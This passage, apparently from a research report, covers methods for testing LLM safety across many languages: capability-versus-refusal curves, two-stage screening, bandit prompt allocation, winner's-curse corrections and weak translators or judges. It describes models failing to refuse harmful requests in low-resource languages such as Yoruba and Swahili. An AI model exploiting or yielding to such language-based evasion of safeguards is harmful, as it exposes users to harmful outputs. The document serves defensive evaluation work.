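Here u is the share of harmful requests that the model understands well enough to answer usefully, and s is the share of those understood requests that it refuses. The formula assumes that misunderstood requests get harmless answers and that understood requests get either a refusal or a harmful answer. Better capability raises u, which makes the model less safe. It may also raise s, because a model that understands a language better can apply more of its safety training there. The net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

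Earlier results show both kinds of failure. Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so it understood the request but did not refuse. Vicuna gave few harmful answers in Bengali, largely because most of its responses were off-target.

The unsafe response rate may therefore peak at moderate capability. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

| Capability in the language | Understood (u) | Refused if understood (s) | Unsafe response rate |
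|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Middling | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| High | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Very high | 99% | 99% | 1% |

The unsafe response rate can peak even if understanding and refusal improve together. If u and s were always equal, the rate would rise to 25% when both reached 50%, then fall. If the model instead refused the same share of understood requests in every language, the rate would rise with capability, without a peak. Grok's results look more like this second case, with the highest rate in English. Any peak therefore probably depends on the model and how its developer trained it.

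A simple proxy based on capability would fail if the unsafe response rate peaked at intermediate capability. In the table, capability completely determines the rate, but the linear correlation between the five capability levels and the rate is only about −0.2. A tester who saw this correlation might wrongly conclude that capability was irrelevant. A tester with results from only the three highest levels would see the rate rise steeply as capability falls, and would predict a very high rate in the weakest languages, where it is low.

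That low unsafe response rate could rise from 4.5% to 32% if a new version of the model understood the weakest language better but rarely refused in it. When a model passes a safety test in a language only because it does not understand the language, the test needs to be repeated after every upgrade.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could take one model and measure its capability and its unsafe answers, refusals and deflections in a few dozen languages. They could then fit a curve to the log-odds of an unsafe answer:

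ln[ r / (1 − r) ] = a + b·c + d·c²

Here r is the unsafe response rate and c is capability. A clearly negative d, with the top of the curve inside the tested languages' capability range, would be evidence that r peaks there. Repeating this for several models would show whether the peak occurs at a similar level of capability in each.

The capability measure should reflect comprehension. In the mathematics study, web text affected whether the final answer was correct more than twice as strongly as it affected whether the response contained the problem's numbers. A model can therefore do badly at mathematics in a language and still understand a harmful request in it. Reading comprehension is a better measure than mathematics, and so is the share of harmless requests on similar topics that the model answers usefully.

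### Ranking languages and replacing tests

A proxy can help decide which languages to test first even if its predictions are rough. A wrong prediction at this stage leads to one unnecessary test or delays a necessary one. The amount of web text in a language and reading comprehension scores are reasonable proxies, as long as the tester also includes some languages predicted to be safe. Otherwise the results can't show that the proxy is wrong.

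A proxy can also sharpen an estimate of the average rate. Suppose a tester has predictions fₗ for all N languages on a list, from a predictor fitted to other data, and measures the true rates rₗ in n languages drawn at random. The estimated average is

r̂ = (1/N) Σ fₗ + (1/n) Σ (rₗ − fₗ)

The first sum covers every language on the list and the second only the tested ones. The second term corrects the average error in the predictions, so a poor proxy does not bias the result. If the predictions are on the right scale and have a correlation of 0.7 with the true rates, the variance between languages falls by about half. Twelve tested languages would then give as precise an estimate as nearly 24 without the predictions. With a correlation of 0.41, they would be equivalent to about 14.

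Using a prediction in place of a test in a particular language requires much stronger evidence. The tester should fit the predictor to safety results for the same model, and the new language's proxy values should fall within the range of the tested languages' values. The predicted rate must also be below the limit by a margin, which the tester could set to the largest underestimate in held-out-language tests. If the languages are exchangeable, the underestimate for a new language will exceed that margin with a probability of roughly 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of tested languages. Getting this down to 5% takes 19 tested languages, more than the 15 in Multilingual GSM-Symbolic or the ten in MultiJail.

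The margin may be too wide to use. A single miss as large as the 52 points for Apertus-70B in English would make it impossible to certify any language. Zhang and colleagues' held-out-language result for safety does not help, because it concerns rankings rather than rates.

Running a small safety test will often be easier than predicting safety from capability and tokenizer measurements. If the true unsafe response rate is 4%, a test with 200 prompts estimates it with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, provided the translations and labels are sound.

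## Searching for the weakest language

A small safety test is easy to repeat in many languages, so a tester can look directly for the one in which a model is least safe. Malicious users can write in any language, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends adversarial testing in more languages.

### Search and sampling

Engineers who test self-driving cars and aircraft systems treat finding a failure as a separate task from measuring how often failures occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the search for a single failure "falsification". In language testing, a language fails if its unsafe response rate is above the limit in the safety claim. Testers can estimate how many languages fail from a random sample, but to find one failing language they can search by any method, including following hunches.

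A claim about the worst language is false if even one language fails, but it takes more than one unsafe answer to show that a language's rate of unsafe answers is above, say, 5%. Four unsafe answers to 20 new prompts would be good evidence, because a model with a true rate of 5% in that language would give four or more only 1.6% of the time.

A search that finds no failing language is harder to interpret than one that does. When medical trials report no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, a search that finds no failures supports a claim about the weakest language only to the extent that it could have detected a failure.

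Suppose 2% of languages fail. A tester who draws 50 at random misses all the failing ones with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Reducing that to 5% takes 149 languages. The tester needs fewer if the full list of languages is short. If four of 200 languages fail, 50 random languages miss all four 31% of the time, and 105 languages reduce the risk to 5%. But if only one of the 200 fails, the tester has to cover 190 to reach the same 5% risk.

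Veterinarians who look for rare diseases state this limit in advance as a "design prevalence". If it is 10%, their survey has at least a 95% chance of finding a case when 10% or more of the animals are infected. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* points out that up to 10% could still be infected if the survey finds nothing. A tester could similarly state how many languages would have to fail, and how badly, for the search to probably detect a failure.

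Software testers also estimate what a search has yet to find. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of bug as a species and estimates the chance that the next test reveals a new one. The estimate is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If a tester screens 150 random languages and finds three kinds of failure that each appear in only one language, the chance that the next random language shows a new kind is about 3/150, or 2%.

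### Large failures show up in a few prompts

If a language has an unsafe response rate of r, the chance that m independent prompts produce no unsafe answer is (1 − r)ᵐ.

| True unsafe response rate | 5 prompts | 10 prompts | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

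To find languages with high failure rates, it is better to test many languages briefly than a few thoroughly. With 1,000 prompts, a tester could run 20 in each of 50 languages or five in each of 200. Suppose four of the 200 languages have a failure rate of 60%. Testing 50 random languages misses all four 31% of the time, while the brief test of all 200 catches all four 96% of the time. The brief test would miss a language with a 10% failure rate more often than not.

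Most of the collapses in refusal that researchers have found are large enough to show up in a small sample. At the refusal rates Ivanova measured for Qwen2.5-14B in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, the chance that the model would refuse all of five random requests is below 1% in each language. In Belarusian, where the decline was milder, the chance is 24%.

These figures count missing refusals, and a screen that counted only harmful answers could be much less sensitive. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) used a laptop and free software to run 75 prompts in each of six languages on Llama 3.1 8B. A small safety classifier labeled seven of the 75 Yoruba answers (9%) unsafe, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that the same model failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba. The two studies used different prompts, many of the unrefused requests may have received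 harmless, off-target answers, and the classifier may have missed some harmful ones. If the classifier flags seven in 75 answers, a screen of five prompts would flag none about 61% of the time.

It seems sensible to flag every missing refusal first and check later whether the answers were harmful. This works less well for models trained to give safe partial answers instead of refusals, because it would flag those answers even in English.

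### A two-stage screen

A tester can combine a brief screen with full tests:

1. Translate five harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into every language on the list.
2. Flag every language in which at least one answer raises an alarm.
3. Run a full test in each flagged language, with a few hundred new prompts and native speakers to check the translations and labels.
4. Run the same full test in a few unflagged languages drawn at random, to find out what the screen misses.

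Suppose that four of 200 languages have an unsafe response rate of 60% and the rest have 2%, and that only unsafe answers raise an alarm. The screen takes 1,000 prompts and flags about 23 languages, of which about 19 are false alarms. Full tests of the flagged languages, with 300 prompts each, add 6,900 prompts, for a total of 7,900, compared with 60,000 for full tests in all 200 languages. If the safer languages had a rate of 5%, more false alarms would raise the total to about 15,500.

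If the screen doesn't flag a language, that is only weak evidence that the rate of unsafe answers in that language is below a strict limit. When a model gives no unsafe answers to five prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A developer who wants to claim that the rate is below 5% in every language still needs to run a full test in each one.

Disease surveillance uses a similar two-level design. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a plan to draw up to 100 areas or herds at random and test 30 deer in each. Sampling 100 areas or herds corresponds to a design prevalence of 3% among them, and testing 30 deer corresponds to one of 10% within each. For AI safety tests, languages take the place of the areas or herds, and prompts take the place of the deer. The plan assumes that the test never misses an infected animal, which would be far too optimistic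 for an LLM judge.

Testers can also begin with the languages that a proxy, such as the amount of web text, suggests are riskiest. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* calculates that when one group of animals is five times as likely to be infected as the rest, taking 80% of the samples from that group instead of 10% reduces the number needed from 50 to 17. But the calculation depends on the assumed risks. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) took their risk estimates from published studies and expert opinion. They needed to sample 1,241 Swiss farms for a 99% chance of detecting a cattle disease present in 0.2% of herds, while a simple random sample would need about 2,300. If the experts had been wrong about which farms were risky, the smaller survey would have been less sensitive than calculated.

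*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also notes that methods for finding failures tend to converge on a single one. A tester who finds a failure in one language and then tries its relatives may keep finding the same weakness. Dispersion, one of the coverage measures that Corso and colleagues describe, can help detect this. For languages, it would be the largest distance from any untested language to its nearest tested one. The MaxMin algorithm that Ploeger and colleagues used to choose diverse languages keeps this distance small.

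### Allocating prompts with best-arm identification

The flagged languages do not all need the same number of prompts. Deciding how many to give each one is a problem statisticians call best-arm identification, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player has many machines with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Here each language is an arm, each prompt is a pull, and an unsafe answer is a payout, so the "best" arm is the least safe language.

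Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, used this approach to find the best of 100 to 200 models or prompts. Applied to languages, their simpler algorithm would give each language l the score

Bₗ = r̂ₗ + √(a / nₗ)

Here r̂ₗ is the observed unsafe response rate, nₗ is the number of prompts so far, and a controls how much the algorithm explores. The next prompt goes to the language with the highest score, which either looks unsafe or has few results. Zhou and colleagues found the top performer with 5% to 15% of the usual number of evaluations.

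Successive halving is simpler still. After each round, the tester drops the safer half of the languages and doubles the number of new prompts for the rest.

| Round | Languages | New prompts in each | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 480 |
| 2 | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| 3 | 6 | 80 | 480 |
| 4 | 3 | 160 | 480 |

The last three languages end up with 300 prompts each. The whole procedure takes 1,920 prompts, compared with 7,200 for a full test of all 24.

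Both methods look for the single worst language, and they can waste prompts on deciding which of two nearly equal languages is worse. A worst-language claim only requires knowing whether any language is above the limit. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this kind of question. It reports each arm (here, a language) as soon as the evidence shows its rate is above a threshold, and it drops arms that are clearly below. A developer could therefore start fixing one language while the search continues.

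Confirming a large failure takes far fewer prompts than ruling one out. With 200 languages, a limit of 10% and a 5% chance of error, Kano and colleagues' rule needs about 34 prompts to confirm that a language with an observed failure rate of 60% is above the limit. It needs more than 1,900 to confirm that a language with an observed rate of 2% is below it. Sharper bounds than their cautious ones would reduce both numbers, but ruling out a large failure would still take more prompts.

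Adaptive methods can also choose the prompts, but this makes languages harder to compare. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) warns that if an algorithm chooses prompts separately for each system, part of the difference between two systems' results comes from the choice of prompts. In the second stage, a tester should therefore use the same prompts in the same order in every language.

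### The worst observed rate is usually too high

Suppose a model has a true unsafe response rate of 5% in each of 50 languages, and a tester runs 100 prompts in each. The highest observed rate will typically be about 10% by chance alone. The standard 95% Wilson confidence interval for an observed rate of 10% runs from 5.5% to 17%, which excludes the true rate.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is worst when many candidates are close together and nearly disappears when one stands out. If one language had a true rate of 60% and the others 5%, its observed rate would need little correction. The bias also grows with the number of languages. In the earlier example, the highest observed rate would typically be 8% with ten languages and 12% with 200, so testing more languages would make the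 model seem less safe.

An overestimate can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a developer measures a 10% failure rate in the worst language, adds safety training in that language, and measures 5% in a new test. The rate appears to have halved, but it may have been 5% all along.

The simplest remedy is to retest the worst-scoring language on fresh prompts and report only the new result. In the example, the expected result is 5%. Reusing the original prompts would not solve the problem, because they may happen to be hard in that language, which would partly explain why it scored worst.

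If new prompts are unavailable, the tester can widen the interval to allow for having picked the worst of 50 languages. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by 50, which gives an interval of about 4% to 24%. Zrnic and Fithian's method adjusts mainly for languages that score close to the worst one, so its interval approaches the uncorrected one when a single language is clearly the worst. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that aggressive corrections could push the estimate below the true value.

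### Translation, judging and dependent prompts

Search is least reliable in the languages where it could reveal the most, because good translators and judges are hardest to find there. Automatic translators may refuse harmful requests or soften them. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used a language model to translate test prompts into 11 fairly well-resourced languages. In two of their datasets, 978 of 6,820 translations initially failed, though not all because of refusals, and the team eventually repaired all but four. If a tester drops failed translations instead of repairing them, the remaining prompts may be milder. Separate checks found that 1.2% of the audited translations were still in English. In a brief screen, an untranslated prompt would test only the model's English safeguards.

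Few judges are built for hundreds of languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) mentions two models that specialize in labeling unsafe text, one reportedly covering 17 languages and the other 119. Such models learn largely from machine-translated English data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that only 33 of 650 papers mentioning LLM judges focused on multilingual or low-resource settings. Judges are particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages, where researchers are most tempted to use them because human annotators are scarce.

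A weak judge greatly reduces the power of a brief screen. If 60% of the answers in a language are unsafe and the judge catches only half of them, five prompts miss the failure 17% of the time instead of 1%. Getting back to 1% would take 13 prompts. However, a screen looks for obvious failures, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) suggests that judges are better at detecting clear signals than subtle ones. Native speakers can correct false alarms in the second stage, but they can catch a language that the judge wrongly passed only if it is among the unflagged languages drawn for a full test.

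The 1% figure also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose a model's safeguards in some language fail completely on 60% of topics and work on the rest. Five prompts on a single topic would then miss the failure 40% of the time. Spreading the prompts over different kinds of harm helps, but if every language gets the same five prompts, the model may refuse all of them in every language. Rotating several sets of prompts among the languages reduces this risk but makes comparisons less fair. Fairness matters less in the first stage, which is only meant to flag possible problems. Rotation can't reveal a harm that is missing from the tester's list, such as one that depends on local slang or politics.

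### Reporting a failure found by search

A failure found by search does not show how common such failures are. Chouldechova and colleagues describe some adversarial testing as an "existence proof" that is not meant to measure a rate, and Gaikwad uses the same term for the laptop experiment. The experiment's highest unsafe response rate, 24% in both Swahili and Yoruba, comes from one group of 25 prompts. The Yoruba figure is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked. Over all 75 prompts, the rate was 9% in Yoruba and averaged 9% across the five non-English languages. It would therefore be badly misleading to report that models answer a quarter of harmful requests in African languages.

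A tester can both search for failures and estimate how common they are by giving riskier languages a higher, known chance of selection. Corso and colleagues describe this technique, called importance sampling, for systems that rarely fail. The tester weights each failure by the inverse of that language's chance of selection. Suppose a list has 40 languages that a proxy marks as risky and 160 others, and the tester draws 20 at random from each group. Five of the risky languages fail and one of the others does. The failure rate in the sample is 6 out of 40, or 15%. Each risky language in the sample represents two on the list and each of the others represents eight, so the estimate for the whole list is (5 × 2 + 1 × 8) / 200, or 9%. This estimate is imprecise because almost half of it depends on a single language.
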